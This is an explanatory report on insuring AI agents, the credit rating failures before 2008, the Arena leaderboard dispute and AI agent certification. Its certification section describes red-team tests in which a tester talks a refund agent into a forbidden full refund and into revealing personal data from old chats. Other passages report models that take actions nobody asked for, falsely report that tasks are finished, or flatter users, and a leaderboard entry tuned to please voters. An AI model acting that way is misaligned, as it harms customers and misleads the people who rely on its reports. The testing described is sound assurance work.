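| ElevenLabs, through AIUC | Losses from invented answers and leaked data | Not stated | The agent needs AIUC's certificate; exclusions not stated | Established insurers, not named |
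| Munich Re aiSure | AI that performs worse than promised | Not stated | Not stated | Munich Re |
| HSB | AI liability of small American firms | Not stated | Not stated | HSB |
| Armilla | Legal costs and compensation for AI errors | $25 million | The 2025 version required performance well below expectations | Insurers at Lloyd's, reportedly including Chaucer |
| Testudo | Claims against users of generative AI | $9.25 million, reportedly | Developers and vendors of AI services | Insurers at Lloyd's, reportedly including Atrium and QBE |
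| Harbor | Risk left after its software has blocked bad decisions | Not stated | Not stated | Harbor |

Trout and colleagues estimate that the highest limit on any stand-alone AI policy is $50 million, and that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

A policy's conditions can matter more than its payout limit. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that Armilla's 2025 policy would have covered Air Canada's mistake only if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations. If a company expects its chatbot to be right 98 per cent of the time, the policy should pay when accuracy falls to 90 per cent, but it may pay nothing if accuracy stays at 98 per cent and one of the usual errors ruins a customer. Armilla's newer version advertises an "all risks" scope, which may remove this condition, depending on the contract's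 wording.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, from invented answers to hijacked agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public material named it, and they warn that the contract wording would probably support coverage for fewer threats.

In several of these arrangements, the company that examines the agent is not the one that pays the claims. AIUC certifies the agent while other insurers supply the money, and Armilla writes policies that insurers at Lloyd's must honour. If AIUC or Armilla approves bad agents, it could lose its backers' trust, so its position is closer to a certifier's than to an insurer's. Harbor has a more direct stake but little money to pay claims. Ten claims of $1 million each would use up everything it raised in October, even if it had spent nothing on its software.

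### Why past claims say little about next year's

Insurers normally set prices from the cost of past claims by similar customers. For AI agents that record is short, and Trout and colleagues argue that it will be out of date by the time it is long enough to use. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a claim takes 18 months to settle, agents will by then handle tasks roughly 23 times as long as the agent that caused the loss could, and few customers will still use that kind of agent.

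The record will also be incomplete. Some failures may go unnoticed because the agent keeps producing plausible work, and many lawsuits end in private settlements whose cost other insurers do not learn.

Trout and colleagues do have some evidence of whether the risk is rising or falling. AIUC combined public counts of AI incidents into one index and measures of use into another. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index mixes lawsuits with near misses and covers only three years, and businesses tend to hide their failures. The estimate may therefore be more accurate for chatbots used by the public than for agents used inside companies.

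The largest losses seem to be growing even as errors become rarer. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature. The company says the statements cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths. An insurer that tracked only errors per conversation would conclude that the risk was shrinking and might charge too little.

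### Test scores as a substitute

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test the agent as it is now, since its history is a poor guide. Their formula multiplies the cost of a typical failure by the chance of failure and by how much the customer uses the agent. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the industry and the danger of many losses at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin.

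For example, a hypothetical customer service agent holds a million conversations a year, and tests suggest that it gives a harmful answer in one of every 50,000. If each of the 20 harmful answers costs $2,000, the expected loss is $40,000. The insurer multiplies this by 1.5 because the agent gives financial advice, which brings it to $60,000. Good safeguards reduce the figure by a fifth to $48,000, and the risk of shared faults raises it by a quarter to $60,000. The insurer's margin is 20 per cent of the premium, so the premium is $75,000.

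If the company then halves the agent's error rate, the premium falls to $37,500, whereas a premium based on revenue would not change. This pricing gives the company the incentive to improve that most cyber policies failed to provide, and the insurer can offer it before paying any claims.

But the price depends on a failure rate that is difficult to measure. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. Even if an agent passed that many without failing, an insurer could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,950 attempts. At a million conversations a year, a failure rate near that limit would mean more than 500 harmful answers and a loss of about $1 million, 25 times the figure in the example. ElevenLabs' tests were also spread over 14 kinds of risk, with an average of about 400 tests for each.

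The tests are deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but only experience can show by how much. A run of 150,000 realistic conversations without a failure would support the one-in-50,000 rate. An agent can complete that many quickly, but someone has to judge every answer. If another AI does the judging, it may miss the same errors, as Catalini and colleagues warned.

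A score also becomes outdated when an AI company replaces the model, which the insurer may not notice. Trout and colleagues suggest quarterly tests. They also want model providers to send insurers data on which version a customer uses and how heavily, much as some car insurers collect data from a device in the car. Insurers could then charge by use, but providers would have to share information about their customers.

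Nuclear insurance gives some reason to think that expert judgement can make up for missing claims data. Insurers estimated that serious reactor accidents would happen once per 400 years of operation, while a government report of the time estimated once per 20,000. The insurers' estimate was within a factor of ten of the actual rate. This may not carry over to AI agents, because a reactor changes little from one year to the next and the insurers' engineers could inspect every plant.

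Not all insurers go into this much detail. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour. It bases the quote on the base model's provider, the application and the nature of the business. That may be enough to set a sensible average price, but two companies using the same model for the same purpose could pay the same premium even if only one has a person checking the agent's decisions.

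### When a thousand policies fail together

Insurance works because customers' losses rarely coincide. If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss, and the losses are independent, it can expect about ten a year. They will cost $10 million, give or take about $3 million.

Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and the 1 per cent is the chance that a fault in it harms them all at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

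The insurer must have the money ready, and investors want a return on money they cannot use elsewhere. The table assumes a return of 8 per cent a year. In the middle row, which is closer to the present market, 800 of the customers are split equally among three models, each with its own 1 per cent chance of failure, and the other 200 have independent losses.

| What the customers share | Average yearly cost | A bad year | Money to keep ready | Cost of keeping it, per policy |
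|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | Over $20 million, fewer than two years in 1,000 | $20 million | $1,600 |
| One of three models | $10 million | About $270 million, three years in 100 | $270 million | $21,600 |
| A single model | $10 million | $1 billion, one year in 100 | $1 billion | $80,000 |

A customer in the last row would have to pay about $90,000 a year for protection against a loss that averages $10,000, and few would buy it. An insurer could charge less by setting aside too little money for claims. Nobody would notice for a long time, because the insurer would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and its profits in those years would look like evidence of skill.

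Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. A mild example of a shared fault occurred in 2025, when an OpenAI update made one of its models so agreeable that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later.

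The danger is smaller than the last row of the table suggests. Each provider runs several models that fail in different ways, providers usually fix faults quickly, and most developers keep a second provider in reserve. But a reserve helps mainly when a model stops working, because a developer has no reason to switch away from a model that is giving confident wrong answers until someone notices the errors.

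Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They quote Aon's Kevin Kalinich, also a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, on the fear of "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Insurers can absorb one very large loss, but not claims from thousands of customers for the same failure.

### Excluding the model's own mistakes

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, including losses from its invented answers. This would protect insurers from a year with a billion dollars in losses, but it could also remove much of the coverage buyers want. Invented answers are among the most common errors agents make, and they often originate in the model.

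To enforce the exclusion, an insurer would have to establish whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault. An investigator might put the same question to the model on its own, inspect the documents the agent consulted and read the customer's instructions. Few claims are large enough to justify that expense. If nobody kept the records, the insurer and the customer would be arguing over guesses about the cause. Trout and colleagues accept that without good records the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from the contract to the claim.

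A customer whose claim fails for this reason could try to recover the money from the model's provider. Whether it succeeded would depend on their contract, and the customer's own customers would still expect to be paid.

Even without that exclusion, the payout can depend on how the insurer counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that if an AI tool repeats an error, the insurer might treat the losses as one claim or as many. Suppose an agent gives 500 people the same bad advice and each loses $10,000, for a total of $5 million. The company's policy pays up to $1 million per claim, after the company has paid the first $25,000. If the losses count as one claim, the insurer pays its limit of $1 million. If they count as 500 claims, each falls below $25,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If the company had to pay only the first $1,000 of each claim, 500 claims would be much better for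 it, because the insurer would pay $4.5 million unless the policy had a yearly cap.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the two towers counted as one event or two. An agent's errors may be harder to count, because they can happen at different times and places.

### Has anyone been paid?

None of the announcements and reports about the AI policies named here describes a paid claim. This does not prove that insurers have refused to pay, since most of the policies are less than two years old and settlements are usually private. But buyers cannot yet see how AI insurers have handled claims, which is the best evidence of whether they will keep their promises.

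There is weak evidence that insurers have paid claims under older policies. Lewin-Smith told Ross that traditional underwriters were worried and were paying claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". Lewin-Smith named no case and sells an alternative to those policies. But OneDigital's *Your Business Uses AI. Does Your Insurance Know That?* describes an insurer that refused a claim over a chatbot's unauthorised promise to a customer, because of an exclusion added at renewal. OneDigital is a broker, and it identifies neither the company nor the insurer.

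Evidence that insurers have changed how companies build agents is just as weak. ElevenLabs says one customer, which uses a voice agent to answer questions about property, made the agent safer during the four weeks it took to earn AIUC's certificate. Insurance is supposed to produce this sort of improvement. But the account comes from the seller, and ElevenLabs gives no error rates from before and after. It also credits the certification process without saying whether the customer bought insurance.

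A more convincing test would compare similar agents with and without insurance, or track agents' error rates after an insurer changed its conditions. Abraham and Schwarcz's question also applies here, because companies that buy AI insurance may already be more careful than those that don't.

### The optimists and the insurers who are leaving

Trout and colleagues think a large company could buy several billion dollars of cover for its agents by 2030. They compare AI to electricity, which insurers helped make safer by funding a testing laboratory. AIUC raised $15 million on a similar idea. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and certificates, and its investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

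The optimists' best argument is that insurers have a reason to check the organizations that test agents. When a safety laboratory approves a bad agent, the laboratory's reputation suffers, but the insurer that relied on it loses money. Insurers should therefore learn which tests predict losses and stop accepting the others. In the honesty condition, this would raise the chance that somebody discovers a skipped check.

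Demand may be weaker than the optimists believe. They cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, in which over 90 per cent of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. If Kenneally is right, most companies have still not bought any. The optimists also estimate that good insurance could add about $200 billion to American output over ten years. AIUC reached this figure by taking an economic forecast and assuming that insurance would move one score of the country's readiness for AI up or down by a chosen amount, so it assumed the effect that the estimate is supposed to measure.

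The forecast for 2030 also depends on insurers pooling their records and agreeing on wording, which the paper calls a departure from how they normally compete. It argues that insurers have less reason to keep AI loss records private, because those records lose their value within months. That is plausible, but an insurer may still hesitate to tell its rivals which customers' agents are failing.

Ropes & Gray reports that even specialists at Lloyd's often decline to cover language models because they find them too unpredictable to price with confidence. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers are prudent to exclude AI from older policies. The disagreement is over whether testing can make the risk predictable enough to insure.

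Insurers can probably price frequent, countable errors. An insurer can test a refund agent on thousands of cases, compare the score with a few months of complaints and correct its price. But testing one customer's agent will not show how many other customers will have the same fault on the same day. Higher coverage limits will therefore depend less on better scores than on insurers knowing which models their customers use and on someone having enough money to pay for the worst year. Trout and colleagues expect that losses above about $50 billion will have to be covered mostly by governments.

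An insurer that refuses to cover a risk is at least being honest about what it does not know. Hunt's rating agency could profit from grading a product it did not understand, because investors bore the loss. An insurer that misjudges an AI risk bears the loss itself, up to the policy limit and as long as it has the money, so buyers can learn something from its refusal that they could not learn from a certificate whose issuer has little to lose.

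## Why did credit rating agencies give top grades to bad securities?

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The best grade is AAA, and grades from AAA down to BBB− count as "investment grade", or safe enough for a cautious investor. Unlike an insurer, the agency pays nothing when a debt it graded highly is not repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three large agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave AAA grades to tens of thousands of securities built from mortgages, many of them risky. They later had to cut most of the grades they gave in the final years of the housing boom.

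### From selling a book to charging the borrower

John Moody published the first securities ratings in April 1909, in a book that anyone could buy and no law required anyone to use. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that the grades nevertheless changed bond yields, the returns investors demand. For about six decades, the agencies earned most of their income from subscribers, who could cancel if the grades were poor.

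Cheap photocopying undermined the business of selling ratings to subscribers, according to *Regulating the Rating Agencies* (Hill, 2005), because one subscriber could pass the ratings on to others. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the company being rated chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Borrowers were willing to pay because the collapse of the railway company Penn Central and other large defaults had made investors nervous.

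In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave borrowers another reason to want a rating by letting stockbroking firms hold less capital against bonds that an approved agency had graded highly. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds came to rely on approved agencies too. At the start of 2003 only the big three were approved, and Hill notes that the SEC did not supervise their work closely.

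### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

A bank can put thousands of mortgages into a pool and sell the repayments in slices. The lowest slice absorbs the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after the slices beneath it are gone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool holds 1,000 equal mortgages, that one borrower in ten will default and that each default costs 60 per cent of the loan. The pool should lose about 6 per cent. If the lower slices absorb the first 20 per cent of losses, the top slice loses money only if more than a third of the borrowers default. When people default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce, the share who default will almost always be between 7 and 13 per cent, so an AAA rating for the top slice is justified.

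But house prices affect all the borrowers at once. Suppose there is one chance in 20 that prices fall across the country and half of the borrowers default, while otherwise only about 8 per cent do. The average default rate is still about 10 per cent, but in the bad case the pool loses 30 per cent of its value and the top slice loses an eighth. S&P reported that only 0.52 per cent of its AAA debt defaulted over 15 years, so a one-in-20 chance of loss is roughly ten times too high for that grade.

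Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, made this worse. Arrangers bought middle slices from many pools, such as those that absorb losses between 8 and 12 per cent, and then pooled and sliced them again. If the original pools suffer losses independently, the new top slice, rated AAA, is very safe. But if a national slump makes every pool lose 30 per cent, all the middle slices become worthless, and so does the AAA slice made from them. An insurer whose customers all use one AI model faces the same risk, because their losses could come at the same time.

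The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from a commission set up by Congress, found that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and eventually downgraded 83 per cent of those that received the grade in 2006. A Senate subcommittee reported the same year that more than 90 per cent of the AAA grades on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk (below investment grade).

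### Does it matter who pays?

In July 1974, S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. This was close to a natural experiment, because Moody's had been charging issuers for four years and rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When S&P charged investors, it graded the same bond lower than Moody's did. After the switch, its grades rose until the difference disappeared.

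The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This suggests that S&P favoured its most important customers.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that, after the change, agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors, possibly because borrowers share more information with agencies they pay. This suggests a more favourable explanation, that S&P's earlier grades may have been too low. Both findings can be true, since an agency may learn more about its customers and also favour them. Either way, a shift of a fifth of a category is far too small to raise a junk-rated security to AAA.

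Charging investors would not remove the conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that people rating a company lean towards the position of the investor who pays them, though less so when the company's other investors are sophisticated.

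### Choosing the kindest judge

Issuers can choose the agency that offers the highest grade, a practice called rating shopping. Suppose three honest agencies estimate that 70, 75 and 80 per cent of a mortgage pool deserves AAA, and the right answer is 75. The agencies are correct on average, but the issuer hires the third, and investors see only its estimate of 80. Rating shopping inflates published grades even if no agency lowers its standards. An agency that keeps losing deals this way then has a reason to lower its standards.

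*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as would be expected if issuers had shopped for ratings. Weak securities may also have had fewer ratings for other reasons, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to test how the established agencies, Moody's and S&P, responded to competition.

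Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' grades rose and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Over three years, junk-rated firms defaulted at 7.7 times the rate of investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was low, but at only 2.2 times the rate where its share was high. This made the ratings much less useful to investors trying to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

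Becker and Milbourn's results fit the models of reputation better than two other explanations. In those models, competition reduces the future profit that careful work protects. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that default was not inherently harder to predict there. Shopping for ratings is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did.

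*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question using the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share. After allowing for hidden differences between industries, it found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings, so the effect on ordinary corporate bonds is unsettled. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that Moody's and S&P gave higher grades after Fitch gained share but lower grades after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

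Competition may also have led the agencies to give paying customers what they wanted, as it does in other trades. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, published by Competition Policy International, makes this point, citing a remark by Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, that issuers want high ratings.

### Short histories and generous adjustments

The agencies had little evidence for judging subprime securities, because large-scale subprime lending was new and most of the data came from years of rising house prices. According to the Commission, Moody's had no model designed for the combined risks of subprime loans until late 2006, when it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

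Inexperience alone does not seem to explain the high grades, since it should have made the agencies' judgement calls too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. For 916 CDOs, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the AAA share that a leading agency's main model supported with the share the agency approved. The agency often approved more, and the excess was largest where the model allowed the least. The usual features of a deal did not explain the difference.

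CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the extra AAA share did not reflect merit the model had missed. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA, one category lower. Allowing for both the adjustments and the looser standard, they estimated that the average AAA slice had as much protection as a BBB slice.

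The study shows what the agency did but not why. An analyst may sincerely have thought the model was too harsh. But Moody's employees told the Commission that the company pressed its staff to pursue revenue and market share after it became publicly traded in 2000.

Arrangers also knew what the agencies looked for. Hill, writing before the crisis, reported that arrangers built most such deals to reach a particular grade and that the agencies worked with them on the design. Hill saw little wrong with this, because a structure that is easy to check is useful to investors, and the real fault would be a wrong grade. But if the agencies' test has a flaw, arrangers who can adjust a deal until it passes will tend to find it.

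### Rules that rewarded the label

Regulation helps explain why investors bought the securities. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities made from mortgages. The AAA grade saved the bank money whether or not the grade was accurate, which is why Cole and Cooley blame such rules more than who pays for the ratings.

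Their argument explains the demand for AAA ratings better than it explains why agencies were willing to give them, since nobody ordered an agency to approve a larger AAA slice than its model supported. Ratings also had value in 1909, when no rule mentioned them, so investors do not want them only to satisfy regulators.

The agencies also faced little legal liability for bad ratings. They argued in court that ratings were opinions, which the US constitution protected just as it protects newspaper editorials. The law gave similar protection to the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia. An SEC rule also exempted the agencies from the liability that other experts face when a prospectus quotes them.

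The large penalties came late. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and several states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Moody's settlement equaled less than five months of its 2007 revenue of $2,259 million. Someone who values next year's dollar at 90 cents would treat a penalty ten years away as about a third of its size.

### The agencies' defence

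The best evidence for the agencies' ratings is their record on ordinary debt. According to S&P figures cited by Hill, 0.52 per cent of AAA debt defaulted over 15 years, compared with about 20 per cent of BB debt, which is just below investment grade, and 54 per cent of CCC debt. Such rankings are useful, although they can be slow to change. The big agencies rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy.

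The agencies also replied that hardly anyone, including the government's own economists, had expected house prices to fall across the whole country. That is a fair point and may excuse the model, but it does not excuse approving more than the model allowed.

The agencies had long pointed to their reputations as the safeguard against bad ratings. In June 2007, according to Becker and Milbourn, an analyst reported S&P's assurance that "reputation is more important than revenues". By then, the agencies had already issued their least accurate ratings to investors.

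### What the reforms changed

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. It also set up an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year and made it easier to sue them for fraud. Separate SEC rules require the arranger of a structured security to share its data with agencies it has not hired, so that they can publish their own ratings.

One change failed within days. Congress removed the agencies' exemption from expert liability, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in a prospectus. Another rule required some issuers to quote ratings, and sales of bonds backed by loans began to stall. The SEC then let those issuers leave the ratings out. The agencies evidently thought the legal risk outweighed the benefit of being quoted, and the market could not quickly do without them.

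*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that fear of punishment did not make ratings more accurate either. After the Act, the agencies gave corporate bonds lower grades and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. An agency can protect itself by giving every borrower lower grades, but this does not help investors tell good borrowers from bad ones.

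The reform aimed most directly at ratings shopping never took effect. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Al Franken and Roger Wicker to have a board choose the first agency to rate each structured security. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, but they would not have chosen the agency. The final Act required a study instead. The SEC reported in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and did not adopt the plan.

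Opponents feared that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors would treat a government-appointed rater's grades as a government guarantee. The board could have answered the first objection by sending more work to agencies with better records, but such records take years to build. Douglas Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping led agencies to inflate grades but argues that removing the temptation would not by itself make grades accurate. That seems right given the evidence about models, because an agency assigned in 2006 would have had the same few years of data.

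### An AI leaderboard and its private tests

AI developers also compete for the approval of outside judges. The best known is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one.

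Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could enter many versions of a model on the main leaderboard under false names, see the scores and publish only the best. They used records of about two million votes on 243 models. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The researchers saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

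In their simplest experiment, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The gap was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from luck. With that margin, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points too high. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

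LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The paper's simulation had produced gains of up to about 100 points.

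Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how much the versions differ. If they are nearly identical, a developer can gain only a little, through luck. If they really differ, the gain is larger, but part of it reflects a better model, and LMArena argues that a benchmark is meant to find the best version. That argument holds only if the developer releases the version that won and voters reward what customers need.

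Meta's entry failed the first requirement because its high-scoring Llama 4 model was a special version tuned to please voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made this clearer. The operator also added the public version to the leaderboard. TechCrunch reported that this version ranked below rivals that were months old.

The second requirement is harder to check. Developers can also collect visitors' requests through private entries and train on them. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained mostly on Arena data won 49.9 per cent of its comparisons on a test resembling the leaderboard, while one trained without any won 23.5 per cent. The Arena data brought little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI, not human voters, judged that test. Still, training a model to please the leaderboard's voters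 resembles designing a CDO to suit the rating agency's model.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, adopts some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for.

| What Singh and colleagues proposed | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted; developers get the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
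| A public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number; it depends on Arena's capacity |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal odds, with more showings for new and leading models |
| List every model that Arena has removed | Adopted |

Arena now also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Developers who publish a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will sell. These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's, but a developer can still enter many versions and hide the ones that score poorly.

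In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 that business was bringing in $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Sacra, which researches private companies, says that developers can pay to test unreleased models on the same users who produce the public rankings. So some of the companies that Arena ranks also pay it, as bond issuers pay Moody's. When Arena launched the evaluation service, it promised that commercial interests would not affect how it ranks public models. Singh and colleagues collected their data before the service existed, so their study cannot show whether Arena has kept that promise.

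In October 2026 Arena raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion and presented itself as the neutral third party that AI needs. It also launched a ranking of how well models behave, such as whether they take actions nobody asked for or falsely report that a task is finished. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Buyers may care more about this ranking than about which model writes more pleasing answers, so developers have more reason to seek a favourable result.

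### Where the likeness breaks down

A bond issuer could choose among several agencies to rate one security, whereas Meta chose among several of its own models, all scored by Arena. Arena did not have to lower its standard to keep Meta's business, and there is no sign that it did. Choosing the best of several models can also give customers a better product, but choosing the most lenient agency did not make the underlying mortgages safer.

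Mistakes in chatbot rankings also surface sooner than mistakes in bond ratings, since anyone can try a highly ranked chatbot and be disappointed within minutes. No law obliges anyone to buy a highly ranked model, so buyers are free to ignore a misleading rank. Some would lose that freedom if a regulator or insurer began to require a minimum score.

The difference in speed is smaller for AI agents, whose faults may stay hidden for years. Sacra describes how Arena follows agents through whole tasks and records whether users confirm that the work succeeded, but users can confirm only what they can notice. A leaderboard's votes are therefore a poor guide to slow faults, just as mortgage records from years when house prices only rose were a poor guide to how loans would perform when prices fell.

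## What does a certificate for an AI agent prove?

A bank that is about to let a vendor's agent issue refunds wants to know whether that agent, with its own instructions and tools, will stay within its limits. A leaderboard isn't enough, because it ranks models. Vendors usually respond with certificates. A certificate may cover how a company manages AI, whether its security measures work, or how an agent behaves under attack, and buyers can easily mistake one kind for another.

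### Management, controls and behaviour

ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs its use of AI. An auditor checks that the company assesses its AI risks, puts named people in charge and reviews its own work. Nobody has to test an agent, so a company could follow every procedure and still sell one that gives money away by mistake.

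National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, decide who is competent to certify, and ISO (2025) has published requirements for the firms that audit AI management systems.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A company describes its systems and lists its controls (security measures such as deleting a customer's data when the contract ends). A licensed accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. Because the company writes the list, a clean report shows that it did what it said, which may not cover everything a buyer needs.

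AIUC-1, the standard of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the only one of the three that requires someone to attack the agent. It covers risks outside the scope of SOC 2, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

| | ISO 42001 | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a company's listed controls worked over a period | A particular agent and the controls around it |
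| Who assesses | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | An audit firm for the evidence, AIUC for the tests |
| Who approves the assessor | A national accreditation body | Licensing authorities, under AICPA's professional rules | AIUC |
| What can still be wrong | Any individual agent | Risks the company did not list | Agents, versions and attacks outside the tests |

### One agent goes through AIUC-1

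Certification starts with deciding what to certify. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, from a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, follows an imaginary customer service agent that can edit support tickets, issue refunds through a payments system and read past chats. The vendor and AIUC write down what the agent can do, what data it can reach and which decisions it must pass to a person. That description determines which requirements apply and which attacks the testers will try.

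Next the vendor gathers evidence. The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses refunds as an example. The vendor would produce settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the size or number of transactions, and a log of every tool use.

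Vendors can choose whether to include human approval of sensitive actions as evidence. The requirements to alert staff to high-risk outputs and to let people step in while the agent is working are also optional. A certified agent may therefore pay refunds without anyone approving them, which a buyer might not expect.

AIUC then attacks the agent. In the newsletter's example, a tester talks it into paying a full refund that the policy forbids and gets it to reveal personal data from old chats. The vendor adds a policy check before each refund, sends large refunds to a person, and removes the personal data. AIUC repeats the failed tests until the agent passes.

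A pass on a repeated test is weaker evidence than a pass on a new one, because the vendor may have blocked only the attack it was shown. AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, discussed this problem in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview by Nathan Labenz, who invested in their company. Labenz raised a study in which skilled human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that AIUC runs a few rounds each time, that there is no clear stopping point, and that the market determines how much assurance is worth paying for. A pass therefore means that the agent withstood a certain amount of attack, which depends partly on the budget.

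The number of tests can also mislead. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, counts more than 5,000 scenarios in the test library but explains that many are variants of the same attack. Because a voice agent and an agent that runs code need different tests, the total matters less than how many tests fit the agent's tools.

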